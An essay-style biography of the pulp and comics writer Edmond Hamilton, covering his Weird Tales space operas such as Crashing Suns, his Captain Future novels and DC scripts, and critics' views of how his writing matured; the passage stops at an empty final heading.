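# Edmond Hamilton (1904–1977), writer of pulp science fiction and superhero comics

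## How did Edmond Hamilton become the "World Wrecker" of the pulp magazines?

Edmond Hamilton (1904–1977) was an American writer of popular science fiction whose career lasted fifty years. His first story appeared in 1926 in *Weird Tales*, a pulp, or cheap fiction magazine printed on wood-pulp paper, that paid its writers by the word. Two years later he turned to space opera, interplanetary or galactic adventure fiction with fleets, alien enemies and whole worlds at stake. In the 1940s he wrote most of the novels about Captain Future, a scientist-hero for teenage readers, and he also scripted Superman, Batman and other comics for DC until 1966. On December 31, 1946, he married Leigh Brackett, a science fiction writer and Hollywood screenwriter. His later novels, such as *The Haunted Stars* (1960), are darker and more carefully made than his early work. The nickname "World Wrecker" comes from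 that early work, especially the stories he wrote for *Weird Tales* in his twenties.

### From Westminster College to the railroad yard

The fullest account of Hamilton's youth is in *Seekers of Tomorrow*, by the science fiction historian Moskowitz, who quotes Hamilton's recollections. Hamilton was born in Youngstown, Ohio, to a newspaper cartoonist and a former schoolteacher, and spent his first years on a farm with no electricity, water or gas. The family moved to New Castle, Pennsylvania, in 1911. He entered high school at ten, finished at fourteen, and in the fall of 1919 enrolled at Westminster College, a Presbyterian school nearby. He majored in physics and had the highest I.Q. score in the freshman class. His classes bored him by his sophomore year, when, he remembered, "I smoked a briar pipe and read Shaw, O'Neill, and Ibsen."

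Hamilton left college in his third year, at seventeen, without a degree. Sources differ on why. He "flunked out" according to Famous and Forgotten Fiction's *The Edmond Hamilton Collection*, and "dropped out" according to Amazing Stories' *Man of Two Worlds!*, a notice of Glen Cadigan's biography of him. Moskowitz writes that the college expelled him for repeatedly cutting chapel. That version deserves the most weight because it is the most specific and because Hamilton was alive to correct it; Moskowitz's profile of him ran in the issue reviewed in Black Gate's *Amazing Stories, October 1963*. The accounts may also be compatible, since a bored boy who skipped chapel may well have skipped lectures too.

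The Pennsylvania Railroad hired Hamilton as a yard clerk. When it eliminated the position in late 1924, he began writing a story, and Moskowitz reports that he never worked for a salary again.

Hamilton became fascinated with Mars before he could read. He told Truesdale and McGuire (1976), in *Classic Leigh Brackett & Edmond Hamilton Interview*, that at the age of four he got hold of a magazine with an article by H. G. Wells about the creatures of Mars, and looked at the pictures until the magazine wore out. He said his whole generation tried to copy Edgar Rice Burroughs, who wrote swashbuckling adventures set on Mars. But he modeled the story he wrote in the winter of his unemployment on the work of A. Merritt, a star of the pulp *Argosy*, whose ornate tales of lost cities he had discovered at college.

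### Learning in print

Pulp writers were freelancers who mailed finished stories to editors, who bought them, refused them or asked for changes. In the mid-1920s hardly any editors wanted science fiction. *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to it, started only in April 1926. The other markets were *Argosy* and *Weird Tales*, which usually ran at least one science fiction story an issue. The pay was poor, but manuscripts were scarce, which helped beginners. Editors were "very anxious for printable material," Hamilton told Truesdale and McGuire, so he and his friends could get published and earn a little while they learned to write. He thought nobody would have bought his first story if he had submitted it in 1976. The pulps' low prestige also helped. Respectable weeklies such as *The Saturday Evening Post* had taboos, but in the pulps, he said, a writer could do anything as long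 as it was effective.

Readers of *Weird Tales* voted for their favorite stories, and the editor, Farnsworth Wright, printed the results. In Hamilton's debut, "The Monster-God of Mamurth" (August 1926), an explorer in the North African desert finds a city with invisible walls and the invisible giant spider its people once worshipped. He throws a building block toward the sound of its approach, and the spider's blood makes it visible. According to Moskowitz, readers ranked the story second in the issue, behind the only one Merritt ever submitted to the magazine and ahead of one by H. P. Lovecraft. "The Metal Giants," published that December, received three times as many votes as its nearest rival. Moskowitz added up the first and second places for 1927 to 1929 and found that Hamilton was the most popular author in *Weird Tales*, at a time when Lovecraft and Robert E. Howard were also contributors.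 By 1948 the magazine had published 79 of his works.

This run became a legend, but accounts of it differ. Brackett told Truesdale and McGuire that her husband sold the first story he ever wrote and then the next forty without a rejection, until someone wanted changes to the forty-first. Jack Williamson, a fellow pulp writer and lifelong friend, recalled in a tribute published with the interview that Hamilton had once spoken of forty acceptances in a row from *Weird Tales* alone. Hamilton, sitting beside Brackett, gave no figure. He said only that *Weird Tales* had never rejected him, and that the man who wanted changes was David Lasser of *Wonder Stories*.

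All three left out an initial rejection. Moskowitz records that Wright turned down Hamilton's first story, then called "Beyond the Unseen Wall", because its ending was unclear, and accepted a rewritten version almost a year later. Moskowitz's account is credible because he knew the discarded title and the reason for the refusal. He agrees that *Weird Tales* took everything Hamilton sent after that, so the streak was real, though the number forty looks like a story passed down in the family.

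It did him some harm. Lasser's request hurt him so much that he threw the story away. "I was spoiled, you see," he told Truesdale and McGuire. Williamson, who first met him in 1931, describes him typing fast with two fingers, striking the keys so hard at the climax of a story that the letter *o* punched holes in the paper. He mailed out first drafts. Readers were voting for him and editors were buying whatever he typed, so he had little reason to revise, or to look for a second plot once he had found one that sold.

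### Two suns on a collision course

The space opera plot was the one that sold, and Hamilton was using it well before it had that name. He disliked the term and teased its inventor, the fan and writer Bob Tucker, that the only true space opera was *Aniara*, a Swedish opera set in space. He told Truesdale and McGuire that people used the term to mean the idea that the conquest of space would be a great adventure.

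*Crashing Suns* (Hamilton, 1928), a two-part serial in the August and September issues of *Weird Tales*, set the pattern Hamilton followed for years. It takes place a hundred thousand years after the first spaceships left Earth, when humans occupy all eight planets under a Supreme Council of eight hundred members. The Council calls home the narrator, a patrol cruiser captain named Jan Tor, and tells him that Alto, a dying red star that should have missed the Sun by billions of miles, has swerved. In less than a year the two will collide head-on and destroy "our universe", by which the characters mean the solar system.

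No existing ship can leave that system. But Sarto Sen, a thin young scientist in spectacles, has just built a small cruiser that reaches the speed of light by riding on vibrations in the ether, the medium physicists once thought filled space. The Council puts Jan Tor in command, and he sets out with Sarto Sen, the burly engineer Hal Kur and a crew of six. On the way they accidentally fly through a hole in the ether, where both light and the engines fail. They reach Alto on the fortieth day.

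Alto has thirteen planets. On the innermost one, a tower ten thousand feet high stands above a black city, and a ray from its top drags the cruiser down. The tower's builders are globes of pink flesh on six insect legs. They burn five of the crew to nothing and lock up the rest, except Sarto Sen, who draws them a picture of two suns colliding. His captors decide he is worth questioning, and over ten days of sketches and gestures he learns their plan. As Alto cooled, the globe-men moved inward from planet to planet, and they have now reached the last one. They mean to ram their sun into ours, merging the two into one great hot star, and live on their old outer worlds by its light. A ball that spins as it rolls follows a curve, so they steer Alto by pushing on its edge with their ray, which has made it spin a little faster. Sarto Sen mentions the danger that too much spin will break the star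 in two.

The prisoners escape and race home. The Council votes to fight rather than use its new star-cruisers to carry a few thousand people to safety. Sarto Sen refuses the post of second-in-command without giving a reason, and the chairman takes him for a coward. More than a thousand ships set out. The globe-men, who have copied the captured cruiser, meet them between the stars, and the human fleet has lost half its ships by the time it reaches the tower with minutes to spare. Then the last enemy ship blows up the tower and the ray with it. The deadline passes. Hal Kur then spots the old cruiser as a speck beside the rim of Alto. Sarto Sen has built his own ray and is using it to spin the star until it bursts. The halves swallow him, the globe-men and all thirteen of their planets, and pass the solar system on either side.

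The physics is absurd, but the arithmetic is surprisingly consistent. Forty days at the speed of light is about 640 billion miles. A star that covers that distance in roughly a year must travel at some 20,000 miles a second, which fits the chairman's phrase "thousands of miles each second". The second voyage takes only thirty days, which makes sense if Alto has moved closer in the meantime.

Hamilton enlarged all this in the six Interstellar Patrol stories, about a police fleet that serves a council of the whole galaxy. *The Star-Stealers* (Hamilton, 1929) again opens with a captain telling his own story from the control room. The pilot reports Alpha Centauri dead ahead, and the captain has him slow down to eighty times the speed of light, though six months earlier light speed itself had been the marvel. The danger is again a star where no star should be, this time a dark one that the patrol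 has to turn aside. The great council scene returns in *Within the Nebula* (1929), where the delegates now include turtle-men from Aldebaran and octopus-creatures from Vega. Aliens, who were only the enemy in the first story, now help to govern, and a human captain takes orders from a council that includes them.

### Wrecker and saver

Readers called Hamilton "World Wrecker", "World-Destroyer" and "World-Saver". According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hamilton, Edmond*, they meant the names as a reward for the scope and color of the action. The names fit a line near the end of *Crashing Suns*, where Jan Tor exults that humanity "had split a sun and wrecked a universe to save their own." Moskowitz hears some mockery in "World Saver". By 1930 readers had watched one man thwart the spider men of a parallel world, the turtle men of the Moon and a scheme hatched on Neptune to split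 the Sun, and they could see that the framework hardly varied. Moskowitz adds that the characters barely exist, and that ships in the patrol stories cross thousands of light-years in days or hours with no explanation.

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Hamilton had no sense of "strategic plotting", so his stories lack cohesion, and he did not know how to time a moment of wonder or find an angle that would make it effective. Hamilton, however, told Truesdale and McGuire that he used to plot his adventure stories "very carefully", and Brackett confirmed that he wrote the last line before the first. He called this a fetish and explained that the last line is the last thing a writer says to the reader.

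Hamilton's memory is weak evidence about 1928, since it dates from decades later and the subject came up because of a quarrel over method soon after the wedding. The story itself is better evidence, and it mostly supports him. The ending depends on Sarto Sen's warning that a star can spin itself apart, which looks like a stray piece of astronomy when it comes in the third of five chapters. It also depends on his refusal to serve, which looks like a quarrel between friends. Hamilton could easily have had the closing image, of Hal Kur with his arm flung up toward the stars, ready from the start.

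Yet the critic has a point about the execution, because Hamilton was better at planning his climax than at writing it. The splitting of Alto, the grandest event in the story, gets a few short paragraphs after pages of ray-fire, and the narrator tells the reader how much awe to feel. Working out the plot beforehand also fits Williamson's picture of the two-finger typist, since a man who already has his last line can type fast and mail the result.

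### Who founded space opera?

Hamilton usually shares the credit with E. E. "Doc" Smith and Williamson, though the dates do not support all three claims equally. In July 1930, Amazing Stories (1930) reminded readers that Smith's "The Skylark of Space" had begun in its August 1928 issue. *Weird Tales* began Hamilton's *Crashing Suns* that same month, so neither man can have got the idea from the other's printed story. The remark in Famous and Forgotten Fiction that Hamilton wrote "in the space opera style" of Smith therefore cannot be right about *Crashing Suns*, the serial that started him off.

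Williamson came later than Hamilton. His first story appeared in December 1928, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Williamson, Jack*, and his best-known space opera, *The Legion of Space*, in 1934. He took its four soldiers from *The Three Musketeers*, and was much better at character than at scale. He did a great deal to popularize space opera, which already existed when he began publishing.

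Hamilton wrote about a standing galactic police force before Smith, whose *Galactic Patrol*, built on a similar concept, did not appear until the late 1930s. Smith developed the idea further, turning single adventures into long histories of rival galactic empires, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits him with supplying the sense of build-up that Hamilton lacked. Both writers built on earlier work. Moskowitz traces Hamilton's habit of tossing planets about "like billiard balls" to Homer Eon Flint, an older pulp writer whom Hamilton had read at college.

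Hamilton's influence on later writers is harder to establish, because he published in *Weird Tales*, which had a smaller readership than *Amazing Stories*. Moskowitz puts the readership of *Amazing* at about 100,000 and that of *Weird Tales* at no more than half as many, and guesses that perhaps a quarter of *Weird Tales* readers read both. When *Amazing* bought "The Comet Doom" for its January 1928 issue, the editor boasted of having discovered a new talent, though Hamilton had been a favorite at *Weird Tales* for more than a year. Moskowitz concludes that later writers mostly rediscovered his ideas without having seen them. Merritt, by then an admirer, tried and failed to get his own publisher to bring out the patrol stories as a book, and they reached paperback only in the 1960s. Calling Hamilton a "co-founder" of space opera is therefore fair if it means that he was among the first to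 write it, but too strong if it means that the others learned it from him.

Hamilton did try to get away from the formula. "The Man Who Saw the Future" (*Amazing Stories*, October 1930) has no fleets. A fifteenth-century apothecary visits the twentieth century, goes home, describes what he saw in the only words he has, and is condemned as a sorcerer. Moskowitz calls it a declaration of independence, though Hamilton kept writing stories about destroying planets through the decade, with less and less success. He also wrote horror and, as the Depression reduced his income, detective stories, some under pen names such as Hugh Davidson and Robert Castle. One issue of *Popular Detective* in 1937 contained three of his stories, two of them under other names. His first hardcover was *The Horror on the Asteroid*, a 1936 collection that includes "The Man Who Evolved". Fancyclopedia's *Edmond Hamilton*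 lists a Jules Verne Prize for 1934 without naming the winning story; "The Island of Unreason" (*Wonder Stories*, May 1933) is usually said to have won it, as the readers' choice for the best science fiction story of its year.

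## What did Hamilton do for Captain Future and DC Comics, and what did that work cost him?

As Hamilton's planet-wrecking stories became less popular, two New York editors at the pulp publisher Standard Magazines offered him steadier work. In 1939 Mort Weisinger, an old friend who edited science fiction there, and Weisinger's superior, Leo Margulies, hired him to write a novel every three months about a hero who became Captain Future. After the war Weisinger, who had moved to DC Comics, hired him again. Some critics think the two jobs damaged his reputation.

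### The order of June 1939

Hamilton did not invent Captain Future, though people often say he did. Legends Revealed's *Did Edmond Hamilton Really Invent Captain Future?* (2013) credits Weisinger, but adds that the character was in practice Hamilton's alone. PulpFest's *Eighty Years of Captain Future* (2020) credits both Weisinger and Margulies. The best evidence is the publisher's original order, which Hamilton kept. The fanzine *Pulp* printed it in 1971 in Hamilton's *An Inside Look at Captain Future*, along with extracts from his letters to a Swedish fan.

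The order describes "Mr. Future, Wizard of Science". A laboratory explosion kills the scientist Roger Newton and blinds his wife, and the radiation makes their son Curtis a mutant, "the first superman". Curtis grows to six feet four, has curly black hair and can read minds. A device makes him invisible for fifteen minutes at a time by bending light around him, which also leaves him blind while he uses it. He has laboratories at the North Pole, on the Moon and on an asteroid near Pluto, and a ship that can disguise itself as a comet. One of his three associates is Otho, a living crystal that he wears in a ring.

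The order is dated June 1939, so the series was already planned when the first World Science Fiction Convention met that July. Margulies only announced it there. Moskowitz told the popular story that Margulies and Weisinger thought of the series at the convention, but PulpFest's *Captain Future, Man of Tomorrow* objects that the staff had been discussing such a magazine for months.

"You wouldn't believe what they wanted," Hamilton told the Swedish fan. He went to New York and argued for days. By his account, the editors later changed "Mr." to "Captain", but every other departure from the outline was his own idea. His Curtis Newton has red hair and is not a mutant. A criminal who wants the father's discoveries murders both parents in their laboratory on the Moon. Three guardians then raise the boy: a robot, an android and the living brain of an old scientist. The editors' hero does good because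 he has inherited his father's spirit, while Hamilton's has parents to avenge and a second family in his guardians.

Still, much of the editors' order survived, including the names Curtis Newton, Simon Wright, Otho and Joan Randall, the base on the Moon, and the comet disguise that gave the hero's ship its name. The editors created Captain Future and much of his equipment, and Hamilton developed the hero's personality.

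Hamilton called the first novel "The Horror on Jupiter" and began it with two chapters about the hero's parents, in which the hero is either unborn or a baby. The editors disliked this opening and had him rewrite it. They probably wanted the adult hero to appear sooner, since Margulies was promising fans "the most colorful planeteer in the Solar System" in a letter that PaperBackSwap's *The Collected Captain Future Vol 1* reproduces.

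### Twenty novels and a house name

The rewritten novel, *Captain Future and the Space Emperor*, appeared in the first issue of *Captain Future*, dated Winter 1940. A disguised villain who calls himself the Space Emperor is turning Earth colonists on Jupiter into beasts with a ray that reverses evolution, and he is also stirring up the native Jovians against the colony. The President of the Solar System sends for Captain Future, who flies to Jupiter with his three companions, uses applied science to escape traps, and unmasks the Emperor as one of the colony's own officials. In Schlock Value's review, *Captain Future and the Space Emperor* (2016), the reviewer suspects racist overtones in a ray that makes people "brutes", but also reads the book as a refutation of colonialist attitudes. They liked it much better than a later novel in the series about a villain who tries to corner the market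 in a substance called vitron.

Most of the others follow the same plan, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls "rigorous". Its entry on the magazine, *Captain Future*, describes a "succession of evil (and, more often than not, green) foes". That is more accurate than its other description of the formula, as the pursuit of one villain, Ul Quorn, over several volumes. Ul Quorn, the son of the man who murdered the hero's parents, appears in only a few of the novels. The humorist S. J. Perelman mocked the first issue in *The New Yorker*.

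Hamilton wrote in *An Inside Look* that the publisher paid so little for the early Captain Future novels that they were all "first draft right out of the typewriter". He said that after five or six the rate went up, he began writing two drafts, and the books "improved a bit". *The Comet Kings* (Summer 1942), which the Encyclopedia picks as the best of the series, was the eleventh, so his explanation may well be right.

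Seventeen of the twenty Captain Future novels ran as lead stories in *Captain Future*, and the other three appeared in its companion magazine, *Startling Stories*, in 1945 and 1946. Hamilton wrote seventeen of the twenty. Joseph Samachson, who also published as William Morrison, wrote *Worlds to Come* (1943) and *Days of Creation* (1944), and Manly Wade Wellman wrote *The Solar Invasion* (1946).

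After America entered the war, Hamilton expected the army to draft him, so he resigned from the series. Margulies lined up replacements and attached a house name, "Brett Sterling", which the publisher owned and any writer could use. The army never called Hamilton up, and he returned to the series and shared the name. Three of the five "Brett Sterling" novels are his: *The Star of Dread*, *Magic Moon* and *Red Sun of Danger*. PulpFest reports that an editor's mistake left Hamilton and Samachson with nearly the same plot, and Hamilton had to rewrite *Outlaw World*, which reached print years late. U.S. Customs also seized one of his manuscripts at the Mexican border because agents were suspicious of its maps of Vulcan, an imaginary planet inside the orbit of Mercury.

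Wartime paper shortages ended the magazine, whose last issue was dated Spring 1944. Captain Future returned in *Startling Stories* in 1950 and 1951, in seven novelettes that Hamilton himself wrote. They are shorter and quieter than the earlier stories, and several focus on a single member of the team. In the last, "Birthplace of Creation", Curt Newton discovers that power can corrupt even him. PulpFest reports that readers consider some of the novelettes among the best stories in the series.

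### Why not *Astounding*?

*Astounding* was the leading science fiction magazine of those years. John W. Campbell edited it from the late 1930s and published early work by Robert Heinlein and A. E. van Vogt. Hamilton had known Campbell before Campbell became an editor, and sold him one story. He told Truesdale and McGuire that he had to revise it twice in 1938, first to suit Campbell and then to suit Campbell's wife. He never sent Campbell another story, saying, "I could not subordinate every idea I had into the Campbell formula."

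He also gave a commercial reason. Campbell disliked seeing his writers in lesser magazines, and hardly anyone could live on what *Astounding* alone would buy. Brackett, who sold Campbell her first stories and then gave up on him, explained that he wanted stories with solid science or engineering, and that if he refused one written to his taste, there was nowhere else to send it. Hamilton had spent ten years selling nearly everything he typed, so this was a poor risk for him, whereas Captain Future already had a buyer.

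Hamilton remembered that at conventions afterward, Campbell "couldn't quite see us." Hamilton still defended him in public when fans in England mocked Campbell's enthusiasm for a pseudoscientific device called the Hieronymus machine. A couple of years before Campbell died in 1971, Hamilton walked up to him and demanded to know what was wrong. By the end of the conversation they had their arms around each other, and Campbell told him that old-timers had to stick together.

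### When did he start writing comics?

Hamilton told Truesdale and McGuire that Weisinger asked him to write for DC in 1941, and that he thought it over and declined. Weisinger asked again on VJ Day, in August 1945. By then Hamilton was struggling to make a living, so he went to New York for a week to learn the trade, then mailed in his scripts from home. In "Fifty Years of Heroes", a memoir of the same period quoted in Pappy's Golden Age's *Number 1852 Writer of Other Worlds* (2016), he put the second offer in 1946. He was a freelancer in Pennsylvania or Ohio for most of his time at DC, so the Encyclopedia's description of him as a "staff writer on Superman" in the mid-1940s is misleading. For the first year or two he wrote only Batman.

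The Grand Comics Database, which volunteers compile, credits Hamilton with an earlier story, "Bandits in Toyland" in *Batman* #11, dated June–July 1942. Dark Worlds Quarterly's *Edmond Hamilton Comics 1940s* lists that story, another Batman script from September 1944 and a Green Lantern script from 1945. It also lists several wartime Black Terror adventures for Ned Pines, who also owned Captain Future. The earliest of these is dated June 1945, two months before VJ Day.

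DC did not print writers' names on Batman stories in the 1940s, so someone assigned these credits later, and a single credit from 1942 could easily be a mistake. A whole run of credits for a publisher Hamilton was already working for is harder to dismiss. Most likely, he turned down a regular job in 1941, wrote occasional scripts during the war, and thirty years later remembered the steady work as his start. This would fit most of the evidence, but the 1942 credit remains unproved.

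### Pulp ideas in costume

Hamilton admitted that his first scripts were "very poor". He thought he did better once he moved on to Superman, "simply because it was more science-fictional". When Julius Schwartz, his former agent, began editing science fiction comics at DC, Hamilton expected his old friend to go easy on him but found him as strict as anyone.

Hamilton reused ideas from his pulp fiction in his comics. "Superman in Valhalla" (1948) is close to his 1941 pulp novel "A Yank at Valhalla", and the title of his Batman story "The Man Who Could See the Future", also from 1948, recalls his tale of an apothecary condemned for sorcery. For the first issue of Schwartz's *Strange Adventures* in 1950, he created Chris KL-99, a space explorer whom Dark Worlds Quarterly describes as based largely on Captain Future. In July 1956 he wrote the first Batwoman story, with the artist Sheldon Moldoff,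 and in 1958 he helped launch another spaceman, Space Ranger. A 1965 Superman–Batman story by Hamilton contains the panel of Batman slapping Robin that later became an internet joke.

"The Last Days of Superman" (*Superman* #156, October 1962) is the clearest case of Hamilton using his old methods. Superman handles a container from his destroyed home planet, Krypton, and learns that it held Virus X, which kills within a month. He weakens at once. He is sealed behind glass so that he can't infect anyone, and he lists the great works he had meant to carry out for the Earth. His friends set about finishing them, with help from superheroes of the future. He burns a farewell into the Moon, telling mankind that anyone who does good to others can be a Superman. The virus turns out to have been dead all along. He is sick because a piece of kryptonite, the mineral that poisons him, has lodged in the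 camera of his friend Jimmy Olsen, who has been keeping him company.

*Crashing Suns* had the same ingredients: a deadline everyone can count down, planet-scale engineering projects, and a rescue that depends on something small that was close at hand throughout, as the splitting of Alto depended on a remark about spin. The comic adds a hero who lies helpless while others do the work and has time to say goodbye. These ideas may not all be Hamilton's. According to a comment on the Pappy's Golden Age page, DC editors discussed the story and its gimmicks with the writer, who then wrote to their specifications.

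The Legion of Super-Heroes suited him even better. Its members are teenagers of the thirtieth century, most of them from different planets, and Hamilton had already written about a galactic council that included turtle-men from Aldebaran. The Legion existed before he took it over, but he became one of its first regular writers and wrote about thirty issues of *Adventure Comics* from 1963 on. He added the Legion of Substitute Heroes, a team of applicants whom the real Legion had turned down, the hero Timber Wolf, and the Time Trapper, a villain from the far future. In 1964 he also wrote a new origin for Superman's enemy Brainiac. He gave up comics in 1966 because he and Brackett wanted to travel, to Egypt and India among other places, and he could no longer meet a schedule.

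### A bad career move?

James Gunn, a science fiction writer and critic, wrote in an appreciation that Hamilton "made a bad career move" when he took on Captain Future and then comics, though perhaps a financially necessary one, given how little science fiction paid. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction more harshly describes the Captain Future years as dangerous for his career. It says his absence from adult magazines made it hard for him to win acceptance after the war as the versatile professional he already was.

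Captain Future plausibly hurt Hamilton's standing with adult readers, since he was writing four novels a year that he himself said were "really written for teenagers". But there is little evidence that he would otherwise have made a name with adults in the early 1940s. He had broken with Campbell in 1938, a year before the order for Mr. Future arrived, so even without the series he would have been missing from the magazine that mattered most to his reputation. Nor were other editors waiting for better work from him. Gunn points out that one of Hamilton's most admired realistic stories, published in 1952, had gone unpublished since 1933.

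Gunn's excuse fits the comics better than the novels. Captain Future at first offered regular work, but not good money. Hamilton said comics "paid so much more than science fiction", and he took them up when the pulp market was poor. He denied that the work was "just hackwork", and his editors complained loudly when he skimped, which gives his denial some support. Comics left him less time for other writing. According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, almost everything he wrote in 1949 was a comic script. He told Truesdale and McGuire that he always regarded comics as temporary and sometimes put them off to write a short novel, but also that he was unable to write "as much as I wanted".

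Captain Future damaged Hamilton's standing with adult readers, though he had already lost some of it. Because of his work for DC, he wrote fewer prose stories, but he also gained readers who had never heard of *Weird Tales*. *Amazing Stories*, announcing Cadigan's biography, calls Hamilton best remembered today for his DC work. The biography ran in a magazine about comics history, which may have influenced the claim, but nobody could have made it if comics had only obscured him.

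### Captain Future after Hamilton

The juvenile series has also reached further abroad than anything else he wrote. In Sweden, where a weekly magazine reprinted it, readers formed a Captain Future club. Hamilton told Truesdale and McGuire that one fan repeatedly wrote to NASA asking it to send a Captain Future novel to the Moon with Apollo 11, and that NASA replied it had no room.

In 1978, the year after Hamilton's death, Toei Animation in Japan began broadcasting a 53-episode cartoon series based on thirteen of the Captain Future stories. It was a hit in Italy, Germany and France, where the hero was renamed *Capitaine Flam*. German broadcasters cut about a quarter of the series because they assumed that cartoons were for children. Only eight episodes appeared in English. The German director Christian Alvart acquired the film rights in 2010 and was still planning a film ten years later.

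The American writer Allen Steele revived the character in print. His novella "The Death of Captain Future" (1995), an affectionate satire, won a Hugo, an award voted on by members of the World Science Fiction Convention. According to Black Gate's *A Tale of Three Covers*, Tor published his serious modern version, *Avengers of the Moon*, in April 2017 with the permission of Hamilton's estate. Tor then canceled the two sequels, and Steele took the series to the relaunched *Amazing Stories*, which serialized "Captain Future in Love" in 2018. The original series was a finalist in 2020 for a Retro Hugo, which honors work from years that had no Hugos, according to Amazing Stories' *CAPTAIN FUTURE Retro Hugo Award Finalist for Best Series* (2020). Steele's next installment, *The Guns of Pluto*, ends on a cliffhanger, which ESO Network's review, *The Guns of Pluto*, describes as enjoyable but warns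 readers about. *1,500 Light Years from Home* followed, and then *The Horror at Jupiter*, whose title differs by one word from the one Hamilton's editors rejected in 1939.

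## Did Hamilton's writing mature, and how have critics judged it?

Hamilton's writing improved over his career, but his marriage to Leigh Brackett at the end of 1946 was less of a turning point than it looks. He is usually described as a crude pulp writer who slowed down and matured after the wedding. Fancyclopedia dates some of his best work from the years that followed, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likewise finds that he wrote less from then on but wrote better. However, he had been writing grim, sober stories since the early 1930s, and he was still writing old-fashioned space opera in the late 1960s.

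### What Sergeant Haddon leaves out

Critics usually cite "What's It Like Out There?" as proof that Hamilton's writing matured. The story appeared in *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in December 1952 and became his most frequently reprinted work. The blog Science Fiction Ruminations summarizes it in detail and calls it a masterpiece.

Sergeant Frank Haddon has come home from the second expedition to Mars, which went out in twenty cramped rockets to find cheap uranium. Before returning to his small Ohio town, he has to visit the families of friends who died. He tells Joe Valinez's parents that their son felt no pain and was looking out at the stars. In fact, Joe was injured during the voyage and writhed in his hammock for hours. At a dinner with two other families, Haddon invents an accident in which both sons died. Disease, fear and isolation had actually led to a mutiny on Mars, and the two young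 men probably shot each other. Haddon later admits to one of the fathers that he made the story up.

Haddon lies partly out of kindness, since the families need an account they can live with, and partly because he has found that people can't take in the truth. Everyone asks him the question in the title, and he answers with a small, neutral remark, which the listener matches with something from Earth. When he tells a neighbor that Mars was awfully cold, the man replies that it was eighteen below in town last February. In the end Haddon repeats the comforting version that the men of the first expedition told him and his friends.

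One dead man's fiancée has kept his science fiction pulps, which make Haddon wonder whether some of the others saw Mars more romantically than he did. Hamilton had been writing for such magazines for 26 years.

Samuel Mines, who edited *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, presented the story as the end of a long development. He said Hamilton had passed through a "primitive period" of extravagant adventures and now wrote "grown up" fiction about human emotion. Science Fiction Ruminations notes with amusement that the rest of the issue is rather juvenile.

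### The version nobody would buy

Mines had the chronology wrong. The writer and editor Damon Knight, introducing the story in a 1962 anthology, reported that Hamilton first wrote it in 1933 and could not sell it because editors found it "too gruesome, too horrible." Brackett later found it in a file, and Hamilton rewrote it. James Gunn gives the same date in the appreciation published with Truesdale and McGuire's interview and cites Jack Williamson's opinion that Hamilton could always write this way but editors would not publish the results.

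This is good evidence that editors shaped Hamilton's reputation. In 1933, when he was 28 and known for stories about destroying planets, he wanted to write about the misery of space travel, but he put the story away because it had no market. By 1952 a science fiction magazine was advertising the story's bleakness as a mark of quality. Gunn calls science fiction "an editor's medium" and wonders how Hamilton and Brackett might have developed with the right encouragement at the right moment.

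Some editors were more receptive, though. In February 1932 *Wonder Stories* published "A Conquest of Two Worlds", Hamilton's attack on the colonization of other planets. Some readers liked the story less than the editor did, and one dismissed it as "just another timeworn hackneyed story". According to a reader named Stephen, commenting on the Science Fiction Ruminations review, David Lasser of the same magazine nearly bought the Mars story too.

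The published text is a revision, so the 1933 date doesn't show that Hamilton already wrote as well then as he did in 1952. Stephen says the original was called "Colonists of Mars" and ran to 19,000 words, against 9,000 in print. He describes it as equally bleak but rough and blunt, with hundreds of crewmen vomiting in unison at takeoff, and calls the later version a total rewrite. He seems to have read the manuscript, though he doesn't explain how. If he is right, Hamilton had the subject and mood in 1933 and learned restraint later. The story depends heavily on that restraint, since its best effects come from what Haddon decides not to mention.

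### Fifteen stories out of twenty-one

Brackett's selection of his stories is also evidence against a sharp break in 1946. She edited *The Best of Edmond Hamilton* (1977), and 15 of its 21 stories had appeared before she married him. Lester del Rey reviewed the book in *Analog* and admired its quiet, economical writing, which he thought would surprise readers who knew only the pulp novels. He singled out four stories, three of them from *Weird Tales* between 1936 and 1938.

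Hamilton published far more stories before 1947 than after, so a book covering fifty years of his work would naturally include many early ones. The selection shows that he could write carefully at short length in the 1930s, while turning out first drafts for the same magazines, but not that his average was as high then as it was later. The Encyclopedia cites the book as evidence that he learned to write like a novelist of the 1960s, which is odd given how much of it dates from before the war.

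In a 1975 interview with the fanzine *Luna Monthly*, Hamilton said that he rewrote his earliest stories but then sold first drafts for years, which he again blamed partly on low pay. "As time went on, I became more careful," he added. He had begun taking more care before he married, with the second drafts of the Captain Future novels. Comics probably helped too, because they paid enough that he no longer had to sell everything he typed.

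### The postwar novels

*The Star Kings* (*Amazing Stories*, September 1947) is the grandest of the later novels and the closest to his early manner. John Gordon, a war veteran bored with his New York office job, exchanges minds with a prince who lives two hundred thousand years in the future, and has to impersonate him while rival star kingdoms prepare for war. The plot follows *The Prisoner of Zenda*, Anthony Hope's 1894 novel about an Englishman who stands in for a kidnapped king. The Encyclopedia considers it less well written than the best of the other later novels.

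In *City at World's End* (*Startling Stories*, July 1950), a super-weapon throws a small contemporary city into the far future of a dying Earth. The inhabitants must survive there and then cope with aliens and the demands of a galactic empire. Hamilton had often put the whole Earth in danger, but here he stays with the people of one ordinary town. He later reused many of these elements in a comic, "Superman Under the Red Sun".

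*The Haunted Stars* (1960) begins with the discovery that long-dead aliens left the secret of star travel on the Moon, along with dark warnings. The Encyclopedia calls it probably the best of his novels and describes its characters as well drawn, which is notable praise for a writer whose early heroes had hardly any personality. The characters also have to understand the danger they face, whereas those in *Crashing Suns* only had to stop it in time.

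The three Starwolf novels (1967–1968) follow Morgan Chane, a tough interstellar mercenary. Famous and Forgotten Fiction regards them as a return to the style of Hamilton's "World Wrecker" years. The Encyclopedia calls the premise antiquated but says the clean-cut, trimmed-down language has won the series admirers. Hamilton was still telling the old kind of story, but his prose was much better. A Japanese company adapted the novels for television in 1978.

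His writing did not improve steadily in between. The Encyclopedia criticizes his "habitual rehashing" of space opera conventions in books such as *The Sun Smasher*, a paperback published in 1959, a year before *The Haunted Stars*. Publishers also made his development harder to follow by issuing his prewar magazine novels as new books. "The Prisoner of Mars", a 1939 story in which Martians invade the Earth for its water, appeared in Britain in 1950 as *Tharkol, Lord of the Unknown*.

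### What Brackett wrote

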